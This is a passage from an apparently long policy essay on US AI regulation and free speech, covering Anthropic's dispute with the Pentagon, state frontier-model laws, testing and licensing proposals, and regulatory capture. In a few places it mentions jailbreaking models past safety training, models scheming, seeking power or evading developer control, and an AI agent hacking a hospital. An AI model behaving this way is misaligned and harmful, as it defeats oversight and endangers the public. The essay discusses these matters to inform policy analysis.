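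A failed negotiation might explain why the Pentagon excluded Claude from its own supply chain, which is all that the Washington case concerned. It cannot easily explain Trump's broader order to every agency or Hegseth's ban on contractors' private dealings. One could therefore accept Katsas's view of the designation under the 2018 statute and still agree with Lin about the orders of February 27. However, Lin also found that the designation under the older statute, which rested on the same memo, was retaliatory.

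Neither court decided that Anthropic's limits on the use of Claude are speech. Lin protected what the company had said about those limits in public and to the Pentagon. Citing *Vullo*, she rejected the government's argument that speech connected with a contract negotiation has no protection. In a footnote, she left Anthropic's claims of content and viewpoint discrimination undecided. Katsas treated the refusal itself as a business decision, and Henderson did not reach the constitutional question. None of these judges ruled on whether Claude's outputs are speech.

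Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) explains that punishing someone for refusing to take part in something is not automatically punishing them for speech, even if they refuse on principle. For example, a printer who won't print army manuals is declining work, but writing to the newspaper about it would be speech. The post still cites officials' insults as evidence of an unlawful motive. EFF, FIRE and the Cato Institute all supported Anthropic in court.

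Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case on October 13, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in late November. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026) predicts that the court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government was expected to appeal against Lin's judgment, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Until a higher court intervenes, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 act.

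### How far speech law reaches

Speech law is most effective against officials who state their reasons. Trump and Hegseth posted their grievances publicly, and the Pentagon recorded its irritation with the press coverage in an official memo. If they had let the contract lapse and bought from a competitor, Anthropic would have had very little to sue over. It is nearly impossible to prove without documents that a quiet decision not to buy was a punishment, and a company that hopes for another contract has a strong reason not to ask for those documents.

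Under Katsas's reasoning, an official who dislikes a developer's views might also get round the First Amendment by turning the disagreement into a contract term, waiting for the company to refuse, and then saying that the refusal was the problem. This would not always work. If the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic's public chatbot stop criticising the war, the term would restrict speech outside the contract, and the 2013 HIV case would be a strong precedent against it. But a court would have much less reason to object to a term about how agencies may use a model, or how neutral their own copy of it must be.

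The dispute is only partly about state control of what AI tells people. The government wanted fewer restrictions on its own use of Claude, and nobody was trying to make Claude favour an opinion or change its answers to the public. But the dispute shows how much pressure a government can apply to a developer without passing a law. It also shows that even a rich company with a strong case may get only a partial remedy, which its competitors presumably noticed. The 38 AI employees who filed a brief in California feared that the government's actions would discourage experts from speaking openly about the technology's dangers.

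Much of the protection Anthropic won came from ordinary limits on government power. Lin also ruled that the government had denied the company a fair chance to respond before punishing it, had gone beyond what the older statute allowed, and had acted arbitrarily. Henderson would have decided the Washington case on the statute alone. Congress could adopt her reading by amending the 2018 act to require sabotage or deceit. A developer that was open about the limits it sets would then be safe from the label, whether or not those limits count as speech.

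## Which catastrophic-risk rules reach what AI says

On November 30, 2026, while Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon's supply-chain label in court, Dario Amodei published the outline of a law that would let the government stop companies like his from training or releasing a model. The two positions are compatible as long as officials who can block a dangerous model can't use that power to change what models say about politics. How likely that condition is to hold depends heavily on the kind of rule.

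Salib, who denies that AI outputs are protected speech, argues that effective safety rules must limit dangerous outputs "directly and broadly", and must take effect well before an output could cause a catastrophe. His reason is that nobody writes a language model's internal rules by hand or can read them well enough to certify that they are safe. A legislature therefore can't prescribe safe code, or guarantee a safe model by regulating training data. It has to let developers train the model, then examine its outputs and attach legal consequences to them.

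Some catastrophic-risk rules treat a model's answers as evidence about the model. If testers find that it will explain how to make nerve gas, for example, the developer has to fix it before release. Other rules make it an offence to give that answer. A third group regulates paperwork, security or computing power and doesn't cover outputs. The civil-liberties objection is much stronger against some of these rules than others.

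### Safety plans and incident reports

The mildest rules require developers to explain how they are addressing catastrophic risks. California's legislature first passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. A much narrower bill, SB 53, became law the next year. A California State Assembly committee analysis calls it "very light-touch". It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

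Those large developers must publish a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk, follow it, and update it every year. They must also send risk assessments to the state (ZwillGen, 2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists further duties, including transparency reports, reports of critical safety incidents and protection for whistleblowers. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must be one of the kinds the act lists, such as a biological attack or a model evading its developer's control.

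New York's RAISE Act was tougher before amendments in March 2026 brought it close to California's law. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). IRMI explains that the act keeps its threshold of 10^26 operations for a frontier model but now uses California's threshold of $500 million in revenue to define a large developer. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

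Neither law mentions opinions. A developer whose chatbot praised one party in every answer would have to produce the same documents as a developer whose chatbot refused to discuss politics. The developer also writes its own plan, so officials mainly check whether the plan is honest and whether the company is following it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) calls this approach "trust but verify" and reports that Illinois has adopted something similar.

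Officials still have some room to abuse these rules. California has yet to settle how detailed the plans should be and how to sort through incident reports, so an attorney general who disliked a company's chatbot could fault its plan for lacking detail. In New York, a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which the regulator in the *Vullo* case ran, will administer the act. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) point out in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the office can also make rules.

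The best protection against officials using these rules as a pretext to punish speech is the narrow definition of catastrophe. It covers harms such as the deaths of 50 people, so an official would have trouble explaining why an insulting answer about the governor was a critical safety incident. Hochul's complaint about specificity was presumably meant to help developers, but specific duties also give officials fewer pretexts.

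### Testing by outsiders

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that federal law go further, with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the labs, a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI, and a link between a model's capabilities and its developer's safety measures. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post on the essay, gives more detail. Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, instead of waiting until release. The government or licensed third parties would test the model. The evaluators inside the labs would have employee-like access, much as bank supervisors do.

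Anthropic had already proposed compulsory tests in June. According to The Decoder, the tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three risks worse.

All such testing literally depends on content, because testers ask a model questions and judge its answers. China's refusal tests work the same way, and the methods used to keep a model from helping a terrorist would need very little change to keep it from discussing a massacre.

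The two systems differ in what they test. Whether a model's instructions would really help an amateur grow a pathogen is hard to determine, but the answer doesn't depend on anyone's politics. Officials decide whether an answer undermines "social stability" according to their own tastes. A testing law would therefore be much safer if the legislature listed the subjects to be tested. Otherwise an agency could add a test for misinformation or ideological bias, and developers would train their models to pass it without any official ever forbidding a particular answer. Colorado's original concern about discrimination and the FTC's concern about "ideological distortion" could both have become tests of this kind.

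It also matters who does the testing. An evaluator inside a lab might see the model specification and the standard that human reviewers use to rate answers. A government could slant a model through these with the least chance of discovery. Either a private or a government evaluator could expose such a slant, but a government evaluator might instead tell a minister whom to pressure. Licensing private testers helps only if officials can't easily revoke the licence of a tester whose findings they dislike.

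There are no settled testing methods yet to constrain officials. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed federal framework, objected that the framework's main requirements relied on evaluation methods and certified assessors that "do not yet exist". If Congress required testing before these existed, the first officials to oversee it would largely be writing the standards as they applied them.

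### Permission to train or release

In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quoted Amodei as saying that if frontier models did not meet high safety standards, their release should be "blocked or reversed". His November outline extends this blocking power to a company's internal training. Blocking is a much greater power than testing alone, which would let a developer that fails publish the result and carry on.

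Mark and Scher (2025) give the most detailed legal analysis of such a power in *Governing AI R&D*. They want the power to survive in court, and they work at organisations concerned with dangerous AI, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They consider a system of approvals modelled on those for aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors. They expect a court to treat it as an administrative prior restraint, the category that covers parade permits and film licences. Such a system can be constitutional if it has four safeguards: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. If a court decided that the system was content-neutral, it might not need these safeguards.

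Mark and Scher argue that safety tests aim at dangerous conduct, such as a model scheming or seeking power, and they contrast this with DeepSeek's refusal to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests. They also admit that the distinction is shaky for systems that mostly produce text. Training also has side effects. Researchers who trained models to write insecure code found that the models sometimes gave malicious answers on unrelated subjects, and safety training can make some political biases worse. A developer that retrained a model to pass a biosecurity test might unintentionally change the model's political leanings.

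The contrast with DeepSeek describes only how an honest agency would behave. Aircraft and drug regulators, whose methods such an agency would copy, rarely handle products that criticise the government. Without rejecting a critic's model, an agency could delay it with another round of tests and mention that the minister was unhappy with what the company's chatbot had been saying about the war. In its memo on Anthropic, the Pentagon counted the company's behaviour in the press as part of the risk, which shows that officials can mix security with resentment even in a written record.

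The four safeguards would help. A deadline makes stalling harder, and clear standards make an invented reason easier to spot. But judges tend to defer on national security, as the Washington court did in Anthropic's case. Mark and Scher fear that ordinary rulemaking is too slow for AI and want a flexible agency, but clear standards give less protection when an agency can revise them more freely.

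Amodei's speed limit leaves officials much less to bargain with. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve the next one. He recommends 60 to 90 days, although Anthropic has adopted only 14 for itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). An official would have to judge whether the new model was significantly more capable, but the wait would then last a fixed number of days, whatever the model said about politics.

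Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days almost laughably inadequate. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where it is sensible to stop the car. Whatever the merits of stopping, a halt that applied to every developer would give officials little influence over opinions, and people could keep using the models they already had. A modest-looking test for "balance" can do much more damage to political speech than a drastic safety rule of this kind.

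### Computing power and research papers

A limit on computing power is the clearest counterexample to Salib's claim that safety rules must act on outputs. A legislature could forbid training runs above a certain number of operations, and inspectors could enforce the limit by checking chips and data centres. They would not need to read any outputs, because the model would not exist yet.

The amount of computing behind a model is only a rough guide to its danger. In SB 53, as reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature found that models from smaller companies, or behind the frontier, might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. A computing limit low enough to catch those models would also stop a great many harmless ones, so replacing output rules with computing limits would mean giving up much of the technology.

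Officials could abuse a computing limit mainly through waivers. Minnesota's tax on paper and ink looked neutral, but it exempted the first $100,000 of supplies, so only a handful of large newspapers paid it. The Supreme Court saw a danger in a tax that could single out so few. A computing limit has a far better justification than that tax, but a regulator who could exempt friendly companies would have a similar power to target the others.

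The government might also want to restrict publication of a discovery about AI training methods, as it does with the design of nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act makes some nuclear information secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. Mark and Scher conclude that enforcing a similar rule for AI research would be a classic prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. Courts would expect the government to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, a standard from the 1971 case in which it failed to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers.

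The government has met that standard at least once. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing what it described as the secret of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court reviewed the order. Mark and Scher think the standard would be harder to meet for AI, because the bomb's destructive power was already documented, while the worst harms from AI are still only predicted.

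Research classification is one of the most dangerous rules on the list for free speech, even though it would not restrict what chatbots say. It would stop researchers from sharing their findings, and it could hide evidence that a model the government favours is unsafe.

### Banning particular answers

Salib wants the law to intervene well short of the worst outputs. Explaining how to make tear gas or rat poison might have legal consequences for a model, even though both are much less dangerous than the nerve agent VX. His concern is jailbreaking, in which users get around a model's safety training with cleverly worded requests. If a model readily explains how to make tear gas, a few such requests may be enough to get it to explain VX.

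A safety margin around dangerous information is sensible engineering but worrying as a speech rule. A protester has good reason to ask what tear gas is made of, and a farmer may want to know what is in rat poison. Someone has to decide how wide the margin should be, and they can cite the same danger each time they widen it. The public loses little if answers about tear gas are only a warning sign in a confidential test, but if the answers themselves are illegal, companies will refuse anything that sounds similar.

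Salib rejects rules about training data because they can't guarantee safety, but output rules can't guarantee it either, since users can jailbreak models. Some catastrophes also don't depend on anyone reading a model's answer. Better security can make a model harder to steal, and if an AI agent hacks a hospital, the law can treat that as a break-in even though the agent did it by writing text. Salib's argument for regulating outputs is strongest for weapons instructions, because the text is most of what an attacker needs from the model.

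A federal statute forbids teaching someone to make a weapon of mass destruction, but only if the teacher intends a violent federal crime or knows that the student does. An AI company answering millions of strangers usually doesn't know which of them is planning an attack. FIRE's advice to rely on existing law before writing new rules therefore leaves a gap, and a narrow content rule may be needed to fill it.

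Mark and Scher accept that such a rule might have to pass strict scrutiny, and they think it could. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government stop a group from training two designated terrorist organisations in peaceful conflict resolution. The government did not have to show that either organisation was about to attack. Mark and Scher think the risk of biological weapons would fit this precedent better than the more abstract risk of losing control of an AI system.

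*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* supports these rules less than it seems to. The law in that case covered work done in coordination with terrorist groups, and the Court stressed that people could still speak independently on the same subjects. A chatbot answering an unknown user isn't coordinating with anybody. Civil libertarians also dislike the case because the Court accepted a security argument for restricting even lessons on making peace. The better argument for the rules is that instructions for a mass-casualty weapon add almost nothing to public debate and could help someone kill a great many people.

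Careful drafting could keep the rule narrow. SB 53 excludes from catastrophic risk any information already available elsewhere in much the same form, which would protect most of a biology textbook. A ban could likewise cover only step-by-step help that makes a listed weapon substantially easier to build. It should leave users free to ask whether a laboratory leaked a virus or how a government once tested anthrax, because officials embarrassed by the answers would most want to ban them. A duty to test for weapon-building instructions and fix any problems found would probably achieve most of the benefit of even a narrow ban. It would also give companies less reason to refuse related questions than a penalty for every bad answer would.

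The table sets the rules side by side.

| Rule | What the developer must do | Who decides | Does it turn on content? | Likeliest misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plans and incident reports | Publish a plan, follow it, report incidents | The developer writes the plan; the state enforces it | Not on the model's opinions | Harassing a disliked company over paperwork |
| Outside testing | Give testers access to the model | Government or licensed testers | Yes, on the subjects tested | Adding political questions |
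| Power to block training or release | Obtain approval | An agency, ideally with court review | As much as its tests do | Delaying approval until a chatbot changes |
| Fixed waiting period | Wait before using a model to improve the next | Congress sets the period; an agency judges capability | No | Misjudging capability to spare a favourite |
| Limit on computing power | Stay below a set number of operations | The legislature | No | Granting waivers to friends |
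| Research classification | Withhold findings | A security agency | Yes, on what researchers write | Hiding embarrassing results |
| Ban on dangerous outputs | Prevent listed answers | The legislature, then regulators and courts | Yes, directly | Widening the list |

### Making companies disclose their training data

Even the mildest rules force companies to say something, and Musk's xAI argues that this alone can violate the First Amendment. xAI is challenging AB 2013, a California law that took effect on January 1, 2026. The law requires developers of generative AI available to Californians to publish a high-level summary of their training data. It does not address catastrophic risk.

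Simpson's *xAI v. Bonta* reports xAI's two main complaints, that the law forces it to speak against its will and that it destroys trade secrets by showing competitors carefully chosen datasets. California replies that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency, which is the language of intermediate scrutiny, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. A federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reports that the court heard the appeal on November 18, 2026, and had published no decision by November 28.

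Choosing training data is partly an editorial decision, so an official could misuse training-data summaries to target a company for using newspapers the official dislikes. But requiring a summary doesn't dictate what data a company uses, and summaries can help outsiders notice that a developer has dropped a whole class of sources. This is valuable to anyone worried about a government secretly slanting AI. The Knight Institute's support for the law makes sense for these reasons.

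The same appeals court has been stricter when a disclosure law asks for opinions. In 2024 it sided with Musk's company X against a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In November 2026 it temporarily blocked California's rules on reporting indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, but let the state require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*.

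A list of datasets looks more like a report of a company's own emissions than a statement of its views on hate speech. The safety plans under SB 53 are harder to classify, because a company's account of how much risk it considers acceptable is a judgement on a contested subject, not a fact like the date of an incident. Simpson thinks the xAI case could weaken transparency laws across the country, and a broad ruling for xAI might well do that. A ruling based only on trade secrets would affect SB 53 much less, because the law lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish.

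## Whether regulation or speech protection entrenches the largest AI companies

A regulation that doesn't restrict what chatbots say can still change what people hear by reducing the number of companies able to offer them. This worry underlies Lukianoff's warning of a government-backed oligopoly. Some critics of the civil-liberties case worry instead that strong speech protection would keep the same few companies dominant by blocking laws meant to hold them accountable.

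*Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) notes that regulatory capture can serve other special interests as well as the regulated industry. Capture does not require bribery. If obeying a rule costs every firm about the same, the rule burdens the smallest firms most, even if its drafters never thought about competition. Large firms may also help write the rules. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that lawmakers who know little about a fast-moving technology turn to experts, who in AI mostly work for the dominant companies.

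### What a fixed cost does

This example uses invented figures. Wren is a small AI developer and Titan is a very large one, and both have a 10% profit margin. A new law requires yearly risk assessments, outside tests and an incident-reporting desk. Complying costs each company $4 million a year.

| Invented figures | Wren | Titan |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $20 million | $20 billion |
| Profit before the law | $2 million | $2 billion |
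| Compliance cost as a share of revenue | 20% | 0.02% |
| Profit under the law, no exemption | a loss of $2 million | $1.996 billion |
| Profit if firms under $500 million in revenue are exempt | $2 million | $1.996 billion |

Without an exemption, Wren has to raise its prices by about a fifth, cut costs, or sell itself to a company like Titan. The same cost would barely affect Titan. An exemption set at $500 million, the threshold California and New York use for their heavier duties, fully solves Wren's problem.

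The $500 million threshold creates a smaller problem for a company just below it. Heron earns $499 million a year in revenue and just under $50 million in profit. Once its revenue passes $500 million, it must pay the full $4 million in compliance costs, so at the same profit margin it is worse off until revenue reaches about $540 million. A fast-growing AI company might get there in a few months. But if compliance cost $40 million, Heron would be worse off until it reached $900 million, and selling to Titan might become attractive. Lawmakers could reduce the jump in costs by phasing in the duties as revenue grows.

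The exemption does less for open-weight models, because some duties are hard to meet however much a developer spends. Suppose the law also requires developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model within a day. Titan can comply by switching off its servers. Another large company, Commons, publishes its model's parameters for anyone to download and cannot recall the copies, so it stops publishing. If Wren was planning to build its product on Commons's next model, it must now rent one from Titan, even though the law never applied to Wren. People who wanted a model that no official could alter after release would also lose that option.

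Better drafting can't fully remove this conflict. VandeHei and Allen (2026) note in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that people can download and customise, because few guardrails may survive. A law that exempted all open-weight models would miss some of the systems that worry these advocates most.

A size exemption also doesn't address unfairness between large firms. If Titan already pays for outside testing, a law that requires it costs Titan nothing extra, while a rival of the same size has to spend another $4 million. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. It gives a company a reason to support regulation that requires what it already does, though those practices may still be good ones.

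### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The best evidence that a digital rule can favour the largest companies comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect on May 25, 2018. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied the vendors that supply websites with advertising, hosting, visitor statistics and social-media tools. During 2018, they repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites through a connection that made them appear to be in France. They could identify the vendors each site was using because a browser has to contact them when it loads a page.

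A week after enforcement began, websites' use of vendors had fallen by 15%. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%, driven by the growing shares of Google and Facebook. Concentration rose whether or not a site asked its visitors for consent, so the websites' own choices seem to have caused the increase. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may prefer large vendors for their better products or lower legal risk.

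By the end of the year, overall vendor use and concentration had both returned to their old levels. Advertising vendors, whom regulators criticised most, were the exception. Concentration among them had jumped by 25.3% and was still 6.3% above its starting point. The recovery elsewhere is hard to interpret. Regulators didn't fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, so website owners may have stopped worrying. Vendor use had also been growing for years before the law, and the study had no clean group of unaffected websites for comparison. It also had no data on prices, so it can't show whether the shift raised them.

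The GDPR is an imperfect guide to AI safety laws because it applies to small firms as well as large ones, whereas frontier model laws are aimed at the largest developers. It is a closer comparison for rules that make an AI system's customers liable. Colorado's original act would have given a bank its own duties when it used AI to judge loan applications, and a bank worried about liability might well have chosen the developer with the largest legal team. A frontier safety law gives the bank no such direct reason to prefer a large developer. But business customers could start to expect the safety documents that large developers must publish, and an exempt developer such as Wren might then have to pay for similar ones.

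### What the companies have lobbied for

Large firms can also capture policy by keeping rules weak. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande (2024) interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy, who worried mainly that the industry's influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. Their informed opinions about how influence works don't show that it changed a particular law. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* reports that in Europe, OpenAI urged regulators to interpret the rules on high-risk, general-purpose AI narrowly.

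American campaign money has gone to both sides. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Those early sums don't suggest that the industry is united in asking for regulation, but they show that the companies and their investors, unlike Wren, can afford to be heard whichever way the law goes.

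Regulation could also benefit groups outside the AI industry. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology firms have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. It expects a central AI regulator to face pressure from lawyers, doctors, universities, media companies and others whose business AI threatens. A New York bill, S7263, would stop chatbots from giving any "substantive response, information, or advice" that amounted to practising law, medicine or several other professions without a licence. Barthold calls the bill protectionism and says it would hurt poor people most, since many of them can't afford a professional. The bill would restrict outputs directly, and the big AI companies would be among those harmed.

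### The quarrel over slowing down

In September 2026 the leaders of the biggest labs asked for limits on their own industry, which made it much easier to accuse them of regulatory capture. Amodei published the first part of his essay on September 12. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed within hours, and Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the general direction, according to VandeHei and Allen.

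David Sacks, who had been the White House's AI adviser until March and still chaired the president's council on science and technology, replied almost at once. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports him saying that the companies were themselves the frontier and could simply agree not to build superintelligence. He objected to what they wanted in return, writing that they should stop asking the government to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and stop seeking an approval process that would replace product liability. He also suggested that the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, which had started the new push for reform, was "orchestrated", according to Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*.

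On November 30 Amodei published the outline of his law. The same day, Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and for labs to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Brockman joined the call despite his support for Leading the Future. Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He said it would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses are adopting.

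Sacks is right about how fixed costs work, as Wren's experience shows. But Amodei's outline concerns frontier models, and most custom business models would fall well below any threshold like California's. Sacks's objection would be much stronger if Congress set the threshold low, or if it counted the training of a large open-weight model against every small firm that later adapted it.

The companies' motives are harder to judge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but observes that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The company in front might like a rule that preserved its lead. But a compulsory wait between models probably hurts the fastest company most, and Anthropic had already voluntarily delayed training its next model by six weeks. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way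 to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. This seems sensible, since a company can be sincere about a danger and still draft a law that favors itself.

In response to the suggestion that labs restrain themselves, Amodei argues that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". The labs signed a voluntary agreement at the White House on September 29, but by early December VandeHei and Allen could find no new laws and no real enforcement. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) had already described the warnings as meeting "political intransigence in Washington". If the companies were trying to capture Congress, they had made little progress.

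Product liability, which Sacks prefers, wouldn't spare small firms either. A $50 million judgment would cost Titan about a day's revenue and Wren two and a half years' worth. Broad liability for chatbots' answers is also hard to reconcile with the civil-liberties case for protecting those answers from the state, even as a light-touch alternative to regulation. Barthold argues that when a product's function is to produce speech, a legal duty of care is "a duty to censor".

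### The antitrust suit

On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The subscribers allege that public support for slowing AI development by the companies' leaders amounted to an unlawful agreement among competitors. On that theory, customers would be paying for products that improved more slowly than they would have under competition.

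The companies' leaders had already differed somewhat on the legal risk. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so labs could discuss safety together, while Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

A good motive is a weak defence if competitors did make an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The engineers said that low bids led to shoddy and dangerous work, but the Court would not let them decide that competition was unsafe. Still, a public remark supporting someone else's essay falls well short of an agreement, and the subscribers would have to prove there was one.

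Companies have much more freedom when they ask for a law. In *Noerr* (1961), railroads had run a publicity campaign for laws that would hold back the trucking industry. The Court held that antitrust law did not apply to the campaign, partly because people have a right to petition the government. So AI companies may lobby together for rules that would hurt their rivals. Free-speech principles protect even attempts to capture regulation, and the best remedy is probably for legislators to also hear from people other than the companies' lobbyists.

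### Companies that shelter behind free speech

Defeating regulation wouldn't shrink the largest companies, which would still decide what most chatbots say. Critics on the right and left fear that the First Amendment would then protect the companies from nearly any law a legislature passed in response.

John Ehrett, a former chief counsel to Senator Josh Hawley, and Brad Littlejohn, of the conservative think tank American Compass, make this objection in "The Post-human First Amendment", an essay in the winter 2026 issue of *National Affairs*. Littlejohn's summary in *The First Amendment as Suicide Pact* says that courts have changed free-speech law in three ways over the past 75 years. They stopped treating free speech as the natural right of beings who can speak, so anything that imitates speech might claim it. They blurred the line between speech and conduct, and in 2000 even nude dancing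 received a little protection. They also began to protect advertising, which William Rehnquist and Stephen Breyer, justices from opposite wings of the Court, both likened to opening Pandora's box.

Corporations are increasingly using free-speech claims to fight regulation. *The Disembodied First Amendment* (2023) describes such claims against rules on product labels, marketing and ordinary business licences. In the AI industry, Character Technologies tried to use the First Amendment to end a lawsuit over a boy's death, and xAI has used it against a law on training data. Littlejohn imagines Tesla's lawyers arguing that rules on self-driving cars restrain the "speech" of its algorithms, but this example is weak because a car that brakes isn't communicating anything.

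Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, recounts that from the 1940s to the 1970s, the Supreme Court often asked whether information could circulate freely, even when the obstacle was a private owner. In *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), a Jehovah's Witness was handing out pamphlets in a town owned entirely by a shipbuilding company. The company told her to leave, and the state prosecuted her for trespass. The Court sided with her, reasoning that the more an owner opens property to the public, the more the public's rights limit the owner's.

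Mei argues that since the 1970s the Court has cared more about editorial control, including a speaker's say over which views others attribute to it. Platforms now win almost every case about the posts they remove. Mei concludes that current law protects AI-generated content and probably defeats most laws on how platforms moderate it, but regards this as a failure. If companies can keep using the clause to strike down laws that protect children or elections, Mei writes, it becomes "a generalized veto on governance itself".

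Mei's article is mainly about social media, and it calls for a new theory of free speech but does not fully develop one. Reviving *Marsh* would be difficult. In 1972 the Court refused to make a shopping mall admit anti-war leafleters who had other places to go, and chatbot users likewise have other chatbots. *Marsh* also required a company town only to let a woman stand on a pavement, whereas an access rule for AI might require a company to rewrite its model's answers, and an official would then have to decide which views had been left out.

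Barthold replies to Ehrett and Littlejohn that companies publish the news. If business corporations had no speech rights, a government could coerce Fox News, the *New York Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*'s opinion page. He adds that the two never explain how they would distinguish OpenAI or Meta from News Corp, which owns the *Journal*. He also thinks they are wrong to blame *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court's 2010 decision on political spending, because the Court had recognised corporate speech rights decades earlier.

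This is a strong argument against stripping all corporations of speech rights, but a weaker one against a narrower proposal. A court could fully protect a newspaper whose editors read what they print and give somewhat less protection to a developer that never sees its model's answers. Barthold thinks judges couldn't apply that distinction consistently. He may be right, but the *Wall Street Journal* would keep its protection either way.

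### Protecting readers or protecting companies

Rozenshtein (2023), in *ChatGPT and the First Amendment*, asked early on whose rights people meant when they discussed speech protection for AI. The answer affects how much governments can still regulate companies. If courts protect outputs for their readers' sake, a company can object to laws that would take something away from those readers. If courts protect the company's editorial control, it can also object to laws that would take nothing away from them.

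A law requiring developers to publish their system instructions would affect developers and readers differently. A developer relying on editorial control could argue that the state was forcing it to speak and intruding on its editorial process. Readers would lose no answers and might learn why the chatbot avoids some subjects. A law letting people take their saved conversations and settings to a rival chatbot would have a similar effect. The developer might call its memory feature part of an expressive product, but users could more easily leave a chatbot they thought was slanted.

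Readers also benefit from having several independent sources, so their rights are easier to reconcile with antitrust law. In 1945 the Supreme Court applied antitrust law to the Associated Press, whose rules let member newspapers block their local competitors from joining. The Court rejected the newspapers' press-freedom defence, holding that the First Amendment protects the freedom to publish but not a combination that keeps others from publishing. Barthold, who defends both kinds of right, accepts that vigorous antitrust enforcement, privacy law, consumer protection and labour law can coexist with protection for AI outputs.

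Readers' rights would still limit what a legislature could do to AI companies. Under *Smith v. California*, a burden on a bookseller becomes a burden on the public. Similarly, a law that drove small AI companies out of business would leave readers with fewer models to consult, and readers could object even if the law never mentioned speech. Protection based on readers' rights therefore takes into account the concern that regulation entrenches the largest companies, whereas a large company's own editorial rights would be just as secure if it had no competitors.

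Readers need this right whether or not anybody wrote the message. Some critics may dislike this approach because it separates speech from the speaker. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* discusses the historian Jennifer Petersen's phrase for this, a "posthuman conception of speech", in which the law protects messages instead of persons. However, protecting messages also protects the people who read them.

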